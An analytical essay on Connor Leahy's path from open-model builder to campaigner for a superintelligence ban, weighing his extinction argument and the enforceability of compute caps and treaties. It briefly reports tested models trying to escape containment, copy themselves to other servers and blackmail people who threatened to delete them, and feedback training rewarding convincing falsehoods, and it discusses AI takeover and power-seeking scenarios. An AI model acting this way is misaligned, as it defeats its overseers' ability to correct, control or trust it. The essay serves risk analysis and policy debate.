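# Connor Leahy on extinction risk and halting frontier AI development

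## From building open language models to campaigning against superintelligence

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur. He argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, and that governments should ban its development by law and treaty. Before he took up that cause, he built AI models and gave them away. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that reproduced the leading companies' technology and published it for anyone to use. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a London company that set out to make such models controllable, and led it until 2026. He is now US Director of the campaign group ControlAI.

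### Basic concepts

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called parameters. It takes in text and predicts what comes next. At first the predictions are random. Training means running the network over enormous amounts of real text, comparing each prediction with the word that followed, and adjusting the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough rounds the network can write fluent prose, translate and answer questions, although nobody programmed those skills into it. Its makers can test what it does, but they can only partly work out why from the parameters.

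Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Willison's *13 posts tagged "gpt-2"* reproduces a January 2026 calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of the cost of training GPT-2, a model OpenAI built in 2019. OpenAI ran 32 specialised chips for 168 hours at about $8 per chip per hour, or roughly $43,000 in total. Karpathy can now beat GPT-2's score on a standard set of tests in about three hours, for $73. The cost has fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold every year.

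Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. A model that predicts text well is not necessarily truthful or safe, so developers train it further to shape its behaviour. People disagree about how deeply this training changes the model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks. Leahy's definition adds that it can act beyond human control.

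### The GPT-2 reproduction

In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company worried about malicious uses, so it withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and released a much smaller one.

Leahy was then an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich, with no funding and little experience in the field. He spent about two weeks building his own GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he announced a full-size model and offered two smaller ones for download, along with his code and instructions for generating the dataset. One of these, PrettyBig, was slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version, which technically made it the largest publicly available GPT-2 model. He wrote that he would release the full-size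 model on July 1 unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to.

People from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long warned about advanced AI, argued to Leahy that release would set a bad precedent. A lab had withheld something on safety grounds, and an outsider would be undoing its decision a few months later. He accepted this argument. By then he also knew that his copy was not as good as the original. In his *Addendum* he reasoned that even a weak model might help somebody make a better one, so the effect of releasing it was probably small but not zero. He added that his main argument did not depend on how powerful his model was.

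One reader on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, called the decision purely symbolic because the model was worse than one OpenAI had already published. The reader thought the model might still have been useful to people without corporate backing.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports a survey by partners at Cornell University, who asked people to rate the credibility of text from models of different sizes. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, a version half its size 6.72, and a version with 355 million parameters 6.07. So the last doubling in size, which OpenAI had withheld longest, added very little credibility. The sceptics were right that this particular model mattered little. But Leahy's reason concerned the norm of restraint, which has to start with some case, probably a harmless one.

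### EleutherAI and the case for open release

A year later he was trying to release models again. OpenAI had built GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and kept the model private. In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, according to the group's account of its history. They named the group EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Leahy says in the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* that it began as a hobby project during the pandemic. Google's research programme supplied the first compute, and the cloud company CoreWeave later gave the group access to the clusters of chips that larger models need.

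| Release | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | December 2020 | 886 gigabytes of selected text for training language models |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | Models of up to 2.7 billion parameters |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | A model of 6 billion parameters |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | A model of 20 billion parameters |

Stella Biderman, who later helped run EleutherAI, told the US Senate that three of its models were each the largest open-source language model in the world when they were released. The largest of the three had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

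Leahy's main argument for publishing was inevitability. In early 2021 he told VentureBeat, for its article *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, that convincing machine-written content was getting cheaper anyway, and that EleutherAI's choices would not "meaningfully" derail the trend. But the group could change who got to study the models. Academics without large budgets could look for faults such as bias, and EleutherAI could do its own safety research, whereas otherwise everything would stay "locked inside industry labs".

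EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* also pointed out that several well-funded organisations, including the makers of Megatron-LM, PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA, had already built comparable models. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm. It argued that these actors had the money and skill to get the technology regardless, so withholding it would mostly deprive everyone else. EleutherAI members also told readers worried about AGI that their models lagged so far behind the leading ones that releasing them added little to the race, while alignment research that might carry over to AGI probably needed access to large language models.

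One researcher later estimated that if OpenAI had published its code for training GPT-3, GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived about two months sooner, and a much larger model from Meta only two weeks sooner. If that is roughly right, open code helps volunteers a lot and big companies only a little, which fits EleutherAI's claim. The group's dataset, the Pile, fits that claim less well, because companies used it widely. Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, used it for Megatron-Turing, one of the largest language models of its day. Many startups also used EleutherAI's models. "Far behind the frontier" therefore describes the group's models better than its dataset, though none of this makes the group a major cause of the race.

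### Conjecture and Cognitive Emulation

Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, a for-profit company, with Gabriel Alfour in March 2022. *Our Story*, the company's own account, traces its origin to EleutherAI, where members had discussed the risks of these systems from early on, and says Conjecture's founders had always thought control was the core problem. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists the company's investors as Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Arthur Breitman, Sam Bankman-Fried and Andrej Karpathy. According to LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, its first research directions included new ways of reasoning about language models, the history and philosophy of alignment, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations go on inside a network.

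The attitude to publishing had changed completely. Conjecture wrote a policy restricting the spread of research that might speed up dangerous AI, and published it, hoping others would copy it. The company said that many people in the field supported the policy verbally, but that no other organisation publicly committed to anything similar.

Leahy did not think reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of making models behave, would solve alignment. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people like. In early 2023 he compared the result to a smiley-face mask on something alien, and said an unexpected prompt could knock the mask off. That year he and Alfour proposed an alternative called Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm. They aimed to build systems that reason in human-like steps, each of which a person can inspect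 and limit. The Longterm Wiki summarises the aim as "predictably boundable" AI, a more tractable goal than aligning an AGI outright and a stepping stone towards it.

Conjecture explained the idea by comparing it to the work of the Wright brothers, who developed gliders that could land safely before they turned to the motor. In this analogy, a language model is an engine, and the company wanted to build the aeroplane around it.

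An invented example makes this more concrete. Suppose a firm wants to know whether it can leave a supply contract early. It could hand the contract and an email account to one powerful model and ask it to sort the matter out. The model might do very well, but nobody could say beforehand what it would do. A bounded system splits up the job:

1. A language model copies out the clauses on termination, and an ordinary program checks that every copied sentence really occurs in the contract.
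2. The model turns those clauses into a short rule, say 90 days' notice after the first year, and a lawyer confirms the rule.
3. Ordinary code works out the earliest date.
4. The model drafts a letter. No part of the system is able to send it.

If the date is wrong, the firm can find the step that caused the error. It also knows in advance that the worst outcome is a bad letter on somebody's desk.

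The limits come from the system around the model, though, and the model itself is as opaque as before. That is fine for a contract, because a lawyer can judge each step. It looks much harder for work that no available human understands well enough to check. The reviewer then either slows the system to a human pace or starts approving steps on trust, which removes the limit. Conjecture also needed customers to prefer this approach, and believed they would because businesses kept asking for models that act predictably.

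### The 2023 critique

In 2023 an anonymous group published a critique of Conjecture under the title *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. The group criticised the quality of the company's research, its chief executive's conduct and its contribution to the AI race, and advised most people not to work there. It also counted Refine as a failure. Adam Shimi had run this incubator in 2022 to produce independent alignment researchers, and he wrote in a retrospective that it had not met its goals.

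The critics had some support for their view of Conjecture's research. One commenter, who regarded Leahy as a colleague, could name only a couple of posts that met the expected standard, though the commenter allowed that the restrictive information policy might partly explain this. In late 2022 Conjecture had critically reviewed its own first eight months, and a reader of that review praised its candour and agreed that nothing the company had done so far addressed the central difficulty of alignment. However, in *Intellectual Progress in 2025*, Beren (2026), a former employee, claims that he helped start the boom in research on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into pieces people can interpret, while at Conjecture. This is one person's account of his own work, but if it is fair, the critics wrote too early to see the company's most useful result.

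The charge about conduct is harder to assess. A safety researcher recalled Leahy saying he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. The critics took this as a sign of dishonesty. A defender asked how they knew the investors did not share the company's aims, and said that people who had worked at Conjecture told a different story. The colleague quoted above also found the attack on Leahy's character unconvincing. These accounts are all second-hand and don't settle much. When a commenter called the critics' advice overconfident, they acknowledged some uncertainty but stood by the advice. They thought a doctorate or an engineering job at a large technology company would teach people more while adding little to AI capabilities.

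The complaint about the AI race is better supported, because Conjecture described itself as building its own "state of the art" language models, in addition to making systems that use such models.

### The move to ControlAI

In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective on his personal site that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised. ControlAI's goal, set out in its *Superintelligent AI*, is a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

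Leahy had been moving toward campaigning for some time. In March 2023, weeks after proposing Cognitive Emulation, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and in 2024 he co-wrote *The Compendium*, a long argument that AI threatens human survival. Campaigning complemented his work on safer design, because a safer design protects people only if the companies building unsafe ones adopt it or stop, and no Conjecture product could have forced them to do either.

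Some critics thought Leahy's record with open models counted against him. A defender replied that people can correct a mistaken view, but admitted that founding EleutherAI a year after the GPT-2 decision hardly looked like a full conversion. Leahy's 2019 posts help his case. In them he gave up a release he had publicly promised, arguing that restraint has to become normal before the dangerous models arrive, which is close to what he now asks of governments.

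His reasons for publishing at EleutherAI are less consistent with his current position. The heavy-tail argument is about people who misuse a model. It does not apply to a system that escapes everyone's control, since a careful and well-meaning developer could then do as much damage as a malicious one. Leahy can drop it without inconsistency. The argument from inevitability is harder to reconcile with his campaign. In 2021 he held that nothing EleutherAI did would stop models of GPT-3's kind from becoming cheap and common, and he now holds that states can stop superintelligence. Both can be true, since copying last year's model takes far less compute than building the first of its kind, and a volunteer group has none of the powers of a state. But if costs keep falling as they did for GPT-2, a ban that begins with a few very large developers will have to cover more and smaller ones every year.

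## Why he expects superintelligence to end in extinction

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium* (2024), set out the case that AI threatens human survival for readers who know nothing about the technology. The co-authors were Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. Leahy has since put the same case, with small changes, to two committees of the Canadian parliament. It has five premises:

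1. Superintelligence is near.
2. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so they don't understand what they have made.
3. Nobody knows how to control a system smarter than people, and training on human feedback only masks bad behaviour.
4. Uncontrolled superintelligent systems would outcompete people for resources and power, and people would die out.
5. The companies building these systems will not stop of their own accord.

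The authors do not expect malice. They compare superintelligence with humanity, which has wiped out many other species mostly through indifference.

### A definition that includes escape

Leahy's definition of superintelligence makes premise 3, that nobody can control superintelligence, nearly true by definition. In December 2025, he described superintelligence as AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and "capable of acting beyond human oversight and control" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, 2025). A system that outperformed everybody but could not escape its controls would not qualify. It remains an open question whether the systems companies are building will meet this definition. A system that did meet it would be able to escape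 human control, but would not necessarily do so.

In April 2026 he used different wording, warning Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications (2026) about systems that trustworthy, democratically elected institutions cannot control. That would include an AI that obeys a dictator. Such an AI could be a disaster for everyone else, but a human would still be in charge, so it would take a separate argument to show that it leads to extinction. Defining superintelligence by ability alone, and then asking whether anyone could control it, would be clearer.

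### How soon

In a November 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, Leahy defined AGI as a system that can do everything a human can do at a computer, and expected superintelligence to follow in "six months or less". AI research is computer work, so an AGI could do it. Its owner could run millions of copies, which would not get tired and could share anything they learned with each other within a second. This workforce would be so much larger and faster than human researchers that it would not need to be cleverer than them at the start.

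He thinks AGI is close because he sees no special ingredient left to discover. In his view, "agency" and "planning" break down into smaller tasks, and AI is getting better at all of them. He also thinks people misjudge exponential growth, in which a technology halfway to its goal is only one doubling away. Suppose progress has reached 3 units after a century and now doubles every two years. Someone who extends a straight line will expect to wait more than 3,000 years for 100 units, but five doublings bring the total to 96 in a decade.

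This only helps if somebody can say what the units are. In the same interview, Leahy complained that there is no science of intelligence and that nobody can prove how much of it a task such as driving requires. If so, nobody can know that AI is halfway, or that the remaining tasks lie on the same curve. *The Compendium* argues that because no theory sets a limit on AI progress, people should take the rapid improvement observed so far at face value. That seems a fair reason to worry, but a poor basis for predicting a date.

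The dates Leahy gives for superintelligence have moved later. In November 2024 he spoke of a "deadline" in the next couple of years. In December 2025 he told the House of Commons committee that leading scientists thought superintelligence possible by 2030 or sooner. In April 2026 he told the Senate committee that experts widely expected it within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. These remarks aren't strictly comparable, because the first was loose and the later ones report other people's views. Still, the couple of years he mentioned in 2024 have passed without superintelligence, and the earliest date has moved later by about as much time as has passed.

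He was right about the direction, though. By December 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the leading labs' research. Anyone who expected the trend to stall in 2024 has been further off than Leahy. The six-month claim is harder for outsiders to test as events unfold. Leahy expected a rapid step change once AI could match people at a computer, but he also thought the takeoff would be so confusing that nobody would see everything that was happening, and that most people wouldn't realise anything was wrong.

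He also told the senators that it is rare to find an expert who thinks superintelligence is more than ten years away. That is too strong. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which AGI was as likely as not. Even in this group, whose members worry about AI professionally, 27% gave a year after 2035. The survey's definition of AGI covered over 90% of all jobs, including physical ones, which pushed some answers later. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave far later dates. Half of them gave median dates for full automation between roughly 2045 and some time after 2120, though many have probably shortened their estimates since.

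Readers also found careless numbers in *The Compendium*. To show how quickly AI gets cheaper, it compared the 2019 cost of the full GPT-2 with the $20 cost of training a version about a twelfth its size. Its authors admitted mixing up the sizes and promised a correction. The reader who caught the error pointed out that the full model now cost about $250, so the trend was still real.

### Grown systems and the 3% figure

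To explain why it matters that AI is "grown", Leahy retells a programmer's story about the Oracle database, which has some 20 million lines of code and thousands of switches that interact in ways nobody fully understands. After changing a few lines, a programmer runs millions of tests, waits days, and then adjusts the switches until the tests pass. Ordinary software of this kind eventually becomes too complicated to extend. Neural networks mostly avoid this limit because their developers can make a system more powerful by adding data and chips, even if it has many faults that nobody understands.

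In both Canadian hearings, he quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that people perhaps "understand 3% of how they work". Leahy thought even this was somewhat too high.

Recent results are less discouraging. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Most researchers had thought individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

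This does not show a rise from 3% to 90%, because Amodei's figure has no stated unit and because knowing what a part responds to is much easier than knowing what a few million parts will do together. An engineer who knows that a neuron responds to legal language, for example, still knows little about whether the model will give honest legal advice. Leahy said in the podcast that he would accept a step-by-step approach in which developers stopped after each model until they understood every neuron, had a formal theory of the whole and had fixed all the bugs. The new work helps developers understand the neurons. Premise 2 still holds, but the description "billions of numbers and nobody knows what goes on inside" is becoming outdated.

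People have also controlled many things they didn't understand. Farmers bred reliable sheepdogs long before anyone knew about genes. But a badly bred sheepdog can't outwit the farmer, and the farmer can try again with the next litter, so much depends on whether AI developers will be able to try again after a failure.

### Why feedback might not be enough

Leahy uses a dog to illustrate a problem with training models on human feedback. A dog that has had breakfast from one member of the household will beg another for a second, because it has learned which behaviour produces food. Developers who reward a model for answers that people like may similarly teach it to produce whatever people like, including convincing falsehoods. He thinks feedback makes a model reliable enough for a chatbot but nowhere near reliable enough for a system that runs things. He compares improving feedback to building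 taller ladders to reach the moon.

He has some evidence. He told the Senate committee that models under test had tried to escape containment, copy themselves to other servers and blackmail people who threatened to delete them. The July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made such worries less hypothetical. In October 2024, three papers found that safety training carried over poorly from chatbots to agents. Models that refused to explain how to do something harmful often did it when researchers gave them the tools.

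In the discussion of *The Compendium*, a reader noted that one newer model had still refused in 85% of cases when acting as an agent, and suggested that the others had simply not understood the consequences of their actions. A co-author of one of the papers agreed that some smarter models did better, but still found the gap worrying. If training only put a mask on the model, it would be odd for the mask to fit so well in situations the trainers had not prepared for, so "leaky" seems a better description than "only masks".

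Several readers asked why a small flaw should become a catastrophe as AI gets more powerful, since current chatbots understand human values fairly well. The best answer available to Leahy is about scale. An assistant that made one serious mistake in 10,000 decisions would be excellent by human standards, but a million copies making 1,000 decisions a day each would make 100,000 serious mistakes daily. Because the copies are identical, they would tend to make the same mistake at the same time. The required reliability therefore rises steeply with scale, though this doesn't show that the mistakes would add up to a seizure of power.

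The authors also doubt that people could check the work of much smarter systems, and compare this to preschoolers reviewing a million Einsteins. One reader expected it to be closer to smart scientists reviewing slightly smarter ones, who have to show all their working and pass a wide range of tests. The right comparison depends mostly on how fast AI improves. The preschooler comparison is about right if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in six months. If that takes ten years, each generation of systems can help people check the next, and premise 3 looks much weaker.

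Leahy does not think controlling superintelligence is impossible, and he told the senators that generations of the greatest scientists could make a lot of progress on it. He objects to building the systems before that progress is made.

### Millions of competing systems

In most accounts of AI takeover, a single system works out that power would help it reach its goal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call this the Problem of Power-Seeking. Under certain assumptions, they say, advanced AI is likely to seek power dangerously to reach its goals, whatever they are.

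When a senator asked what superintelligent systems would want, Leahy replied, "The true answer is we don't know." He predicted a messy competition among millions or billions of AIs, with different tasks and configurations, for resources and for political and military control. The forces that emerged from it might have simple goals or goals that people would find very hard to understand.

The argument can work without knowing what goals AI systems will have, because competition favours those that take more resources. Suppose a thousand AI-run firms need land for data centres and power stations, and only some are willing to take farmland. Those firms will grow faster and eventually own most of the land, whatever they were originally built to do.

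The weakness in this argument is that firms already compete like this, and laws stop them from paving over everything. The essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues more generally that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals very often settle into a stable balance by cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring each other. One reader of *The Compendium* argued that a billion AIs would have trouble coordinating a revolt, just as generals have trouble coordinating a coup, and might find it easier to gain wealth and influence lawfully.

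Others replied that AIs could coordinate far more easily than generals, because AIs can be near-identical copies with near-identical values. They also argued that people would lose their bargaining position, because trade protects the weak only as long as the strong want their labour. Once AI does all work more cheaply, people have only their land and other property to offer, which a stronger party may prefer to take. They compared this to the enclosure of common land in England.

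I find the replies more convincing about human decline than about a revolt. The reader who predicted a lawful transition also expected AI to end up with most of the world's wealth and power. But people still partly control an AI economy that runs under human courts and police. So premise 4 depends heavily on premise 3, and competition by itself isn't enough to support Leahy's conclusion of extinction.

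### From losing control to dying out

Readers of *The Compendium* criticised this step more than any other. One said that apart from the comparison with other species, it gave no detailed argument for why godlike AI would kill everyone. Another argued that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because as people became richer and better informed, they founded nature reserves and even began trying to bring back the mammoth. The authors accepted that the section was too thin. They said the complaint had come much more from technical readers than from others, and that they were working on better arguments.

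In his 2026 testimony, Leahy said that systems "wishing to take our resources" would probably outcompete humanity and drive it to extinction. This leaves open whether systems would wish to take our resources, and he had no answer to that question a few minutes later.

People who take AI takeover seriously disagree about how many would die. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, and he thinks extinction is unlikely, with a 25% chance. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so he doubts that AI would kill them passively and by accident while it industrialised the planet. That counts against Leahy's picture of indifferent destruction. Yet Levin's average estimate of deaths from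 a takeover is higher than Greenblatt's, at about 89% of people.

Keeping people alive might take few of a superintelligence's resources, so even a slight preference for doing so could be enough for it to spare them. But a few survivors in captivity would hardly count as a success. Leahy said in the podcast that humanity might die at once or survive for a while like chimps in a zoo, and that it would have no say either way. His premises best support the conclusion that humanity would permanently lose control. Extinction is one form that loss could take, and he states it with more confidence than his arguments justify.

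### Why he thinks the companies won't stop

Leahy divides the people driving the race into five overlapping groups. Utopians, among whom he counts Anthropic and many people at OpenAI, believe they must build AGI first to create a wonderful world. Big technology companies want power and now supply most of the money. Accelerationists regard all new technology as good. A small group of zealots would welcome AI replacing humanity, and opportunists join for the money.

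He worries most about the utopians, because people can justify almost any risk for a sufficiently wonderful future. He worries less about a company that only wants profit, because it is predictable and a government can regulate it. He also sees a selection effect at AI companies, where researchers frightened enough to stop building AGI leave and those willing to carry on remain.

Leahy rejects the usual defence of racing, that somebody worse, often China, will otherwise build superintelligence first. He says the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In his view, if China builds an uncontrollable AI, everyone dies, and if the United States races too, everyone dies slightly sooner. This argument works if the chance of controlling the AI is close to zero. Someone who puts the chance at 30% can think that racing is dangerous and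 still prefer their own country's gamble to a rival's. Disputes with Leahy about China are therefore often disputes about premise 3.

Critics also thought *The Compendium* was unfair to the companies. It had accused Anthropic of breaking a promise by releasing its model Claude, and quoted the company as saying that it avoided publishing work that would speed up AI. A reader pointed out that the full passage concerned research publications and went on to explain why Anthropic had delayed Claude and later released it. The same reader objected to the claim that companies only react to harm after it occurs, because several had published policies that set danger levels in advance and required safeguards before a model reached them. *The Compendium*'s stronger complaint was that the companies can rewrite these policies themselves and no government enforces them. A voluntary policy is some evidence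 of restraint, but it gives outsiders little reason to count on that restraint when a competitor is ahead.

### How his confidence compares

Leahy told the senators that extinction was "likely" if someone builds superintelligence. In the podcast he said more bluntly that AGI kills everybody. The 59 respondents to the February 2026 survey gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of them said 70% or more.

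The two aren't directly comparable. The survey included worlds in which nobody builds superintelligence, which should lower the answers, but it counted disempowerment without extinction, which should raise them. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Critics said the organisers had invited mostly people from one intellectual cluster, so the survey can't represent the AI safety field as a whole.

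Estimates vary even more outside that room. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. In a forecasting tournament of subject experts and skilled forecasters, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

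Some of this disagreement comes from how probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of Leahy's five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all five are true at about 33%. To reach 90%, they would need to be about 98% sure of each one. His published arguments don't seem to justify that much confidence in the premises about control and extinction. But 33% would still be an extraordinary risk to everyone alive, and someone who accepted that estimate could want much of what Leahy wants.

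## What he wants halted, and whether a halt could work

Since 2023 Leahy has backed a six-month pause, then a cap on compute, and now an outright ban on superintelligence. These measures would stop different things, and they fail in different ways, though people often treat them all as "stopping AI".

### From a six-month pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that Leahy was among the first 1,100 or so signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. Labs were to pause publicly, and governments were to step in if the labs refused. During the pause,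 the labs were to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit.

Leahy told Fox News that only a handful of companies would have to change anything. He wanted them to work on "reliable, bounded AI systems" instead, which was also Conjecture's plan. No leading lab paused on these terms.

He then went further in an interview with TIME, calling for a "moratorium on frontier AI runs", meaning the training of the most capable models. An internationally binding agreement would cap the compute anyone could use. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed such a cap and a multinational consortium that would put advanced AI under democratic oversight. Miotti worked at both ControlAI and Conjecture. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets two compute thresholds. States would forbid training above the higher one. Between the two, developers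 would have to show that they followed safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits.

By December 2025, Leahy was asking the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics for an international prohibition on superintelligence itself, with limits on precursors such as recursive self-improvement.

| | Six-month pause | Compute cap | Prohibition |
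|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training beyond GPT-4 | Training above a fixed amount of compute | Any attempt to build superintelligence |
| What stays legal | Existing systems and most research | Smaller training runs, some with safeguards | Current AI and stronger systems short of superintelligence, with limits on precursors |
| Who enforces it | The labs, or governments if the labs refuse | States that join the treaty | Each state at home, and treaty members abroad |
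| What ends it | The calendar, once six months have passed | A decision to raise the threshold | Presumably, scientific agreement that someone can build it safely |

Leahy supports the ban because no scientific consensus exists on how to build superintelligence safely. That reason implies the last entry, but he has not said who would judge whether such a consensus had been reached.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

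A great advantage of a compute cap is that inspectors can count the computation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each word-piece of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion word-pieces, so it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft treaty sets its upper threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are about twenty times that threshold, so the draft was far stricter than the pause letter, under which any lab could have trained another GPT-4.

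Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, a hundred times the cap, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. Both numbers are invented. The last column uses a chip speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is also invented but realistic for a good 2023 chip.

| Years after the cap begins | FLOP needed | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
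| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 7 | 7.8 × 10²³ | 250 |

The dangerous system becomes legal in the seventh year, but it becomes easy to hide long before that. A site with 32,000 chips draws about as much power as a small town, while 250 chips would fit in an ordinary office building.

Governments could lower the cap, but to keep the hundredfold margin they would have to halve it every year. After ten years it would be about 10²¹ FLOP, the draft treaty's lower threshold, at which the treaty originally required only safeguards.

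*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes a cleverer rule that counts efficiency as if it were compute. If a lab finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts ten times as much towards its "footprint". The limit on footprints rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 1.6-fold, each year. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, labs would have to cut their actual operations by about 21% a year to stay within the limit. The rule accounts for efficiency gains but makes inspection much harder. Anyone with access to a data centre can count chips and hours, but an inspector needs the lab's trade secrets to measure efficiency, and the lab has a strong incentive to understate how efficient its algorithms are.

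Alfour conceded to the House of Commons committee that precursors are "a moving target", because building superintelligence gets easier over time and more things come to count as precursors. He takes this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to doubt that any fixed rule would last.

### Who would enforce a ban

Alfour's scheme has two levels because he doesn't think countries should act against their own interests or on blind trust. He thinks each country should ban superintelligence at home whatever the others do, since a system nobody can control would threaten that country's security first. Only a treaty can limit the precursors to superintelligence, because no country will give up profitable data centres or hacking tools useful to armies on its own.

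Leahy wants governments to shut down research programmes aimed at superintelligence, limit the open release of models and require a kill switch in every data centre. He also wants them to monitor how many people a company needs to develop its next AI system, since a number close to zero would be a sign that recursive self-improvement had begun.

The first item, a ban on "aiming" at superintelligence, is the hardest to write into law because a system that doesn't exist yet can't be measured, so the ban depends on stated intentions. Leahy says that companies openly boast of the goal, which makes them easy to identify today. They would stop boasting if it became a crime, and they could continue the same research under the name of better coding assistants. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on the precursor rules, which would also restrict some ordinary products.

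Leahy wants an international "trust-but-verify" regime. In the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he describes countries that promise not to build superintelligence, enforce the promise within their borders and impose sanctions on those that break it. If that fails, he would have countries reserve a right of self-defence, as with weapons of mass destruction.

He didn't say what evidence would justify using it, a very awkward question given his own view that people probably won't recognise the first superintelligence until it is too late. A state would therefore have to act earlier, on suspicion, against data centres that may only be running a bank's chatbots. If the suspicion were wrong and the data centres belonged to a nuclear power, the attempt to prevent one catastrophe could cause another. An agreed inspection procedure would reduce that danger, but it would have to exist before the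 first accusation.

Leahy also told the senators that he does not want to slow data centre construction, because the companies would move to China or rogue states. His position has some logic, since a government can only inspect and switch off data centres on its own territory. But it fits poorly with the compute cap, because every additional data centre shortens the time between a decision to break the treaty and a finished system.

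### An off-switch for later

The chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had told the same House of Commons committee that a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible. His organisation therefore wanted governments to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI later. Leahy saw value in this. He recalled asking someone at a large technology company whether it could shut down all its servers, and hearing that nobody there knew where they all were. But he thought it would be too late to press the switch once people saw superintelligence.

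Leahy also dislikes it when people ask for less than they want because less seems more feasible. In a joint essay, he and Gabe criticised people who want AGI progress to stop but publicly argue only for milder policies.

### The ozone layer and the bomb

Leahy's favourite precedents are two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987: the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and a treaty to scrap their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He argues that if Cold War rivals could do this, today's rivals can agree on superintelligence.

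The Montreal Protocol is the more encouraging case. Every country eventually ratified it, and it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. But it covered particular chemicals, a few large firms made most of them, and substitutes were on the way. It started with only a partial cut, and it survived cheating. When emissions of one banned chemical rose again after 2012, scientists detected the increase in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer could absorb a few years of violations. If Leahy is right about superintelligence, one successful violation would lead to human extinction, and atmospheric monitoring would not detect it.

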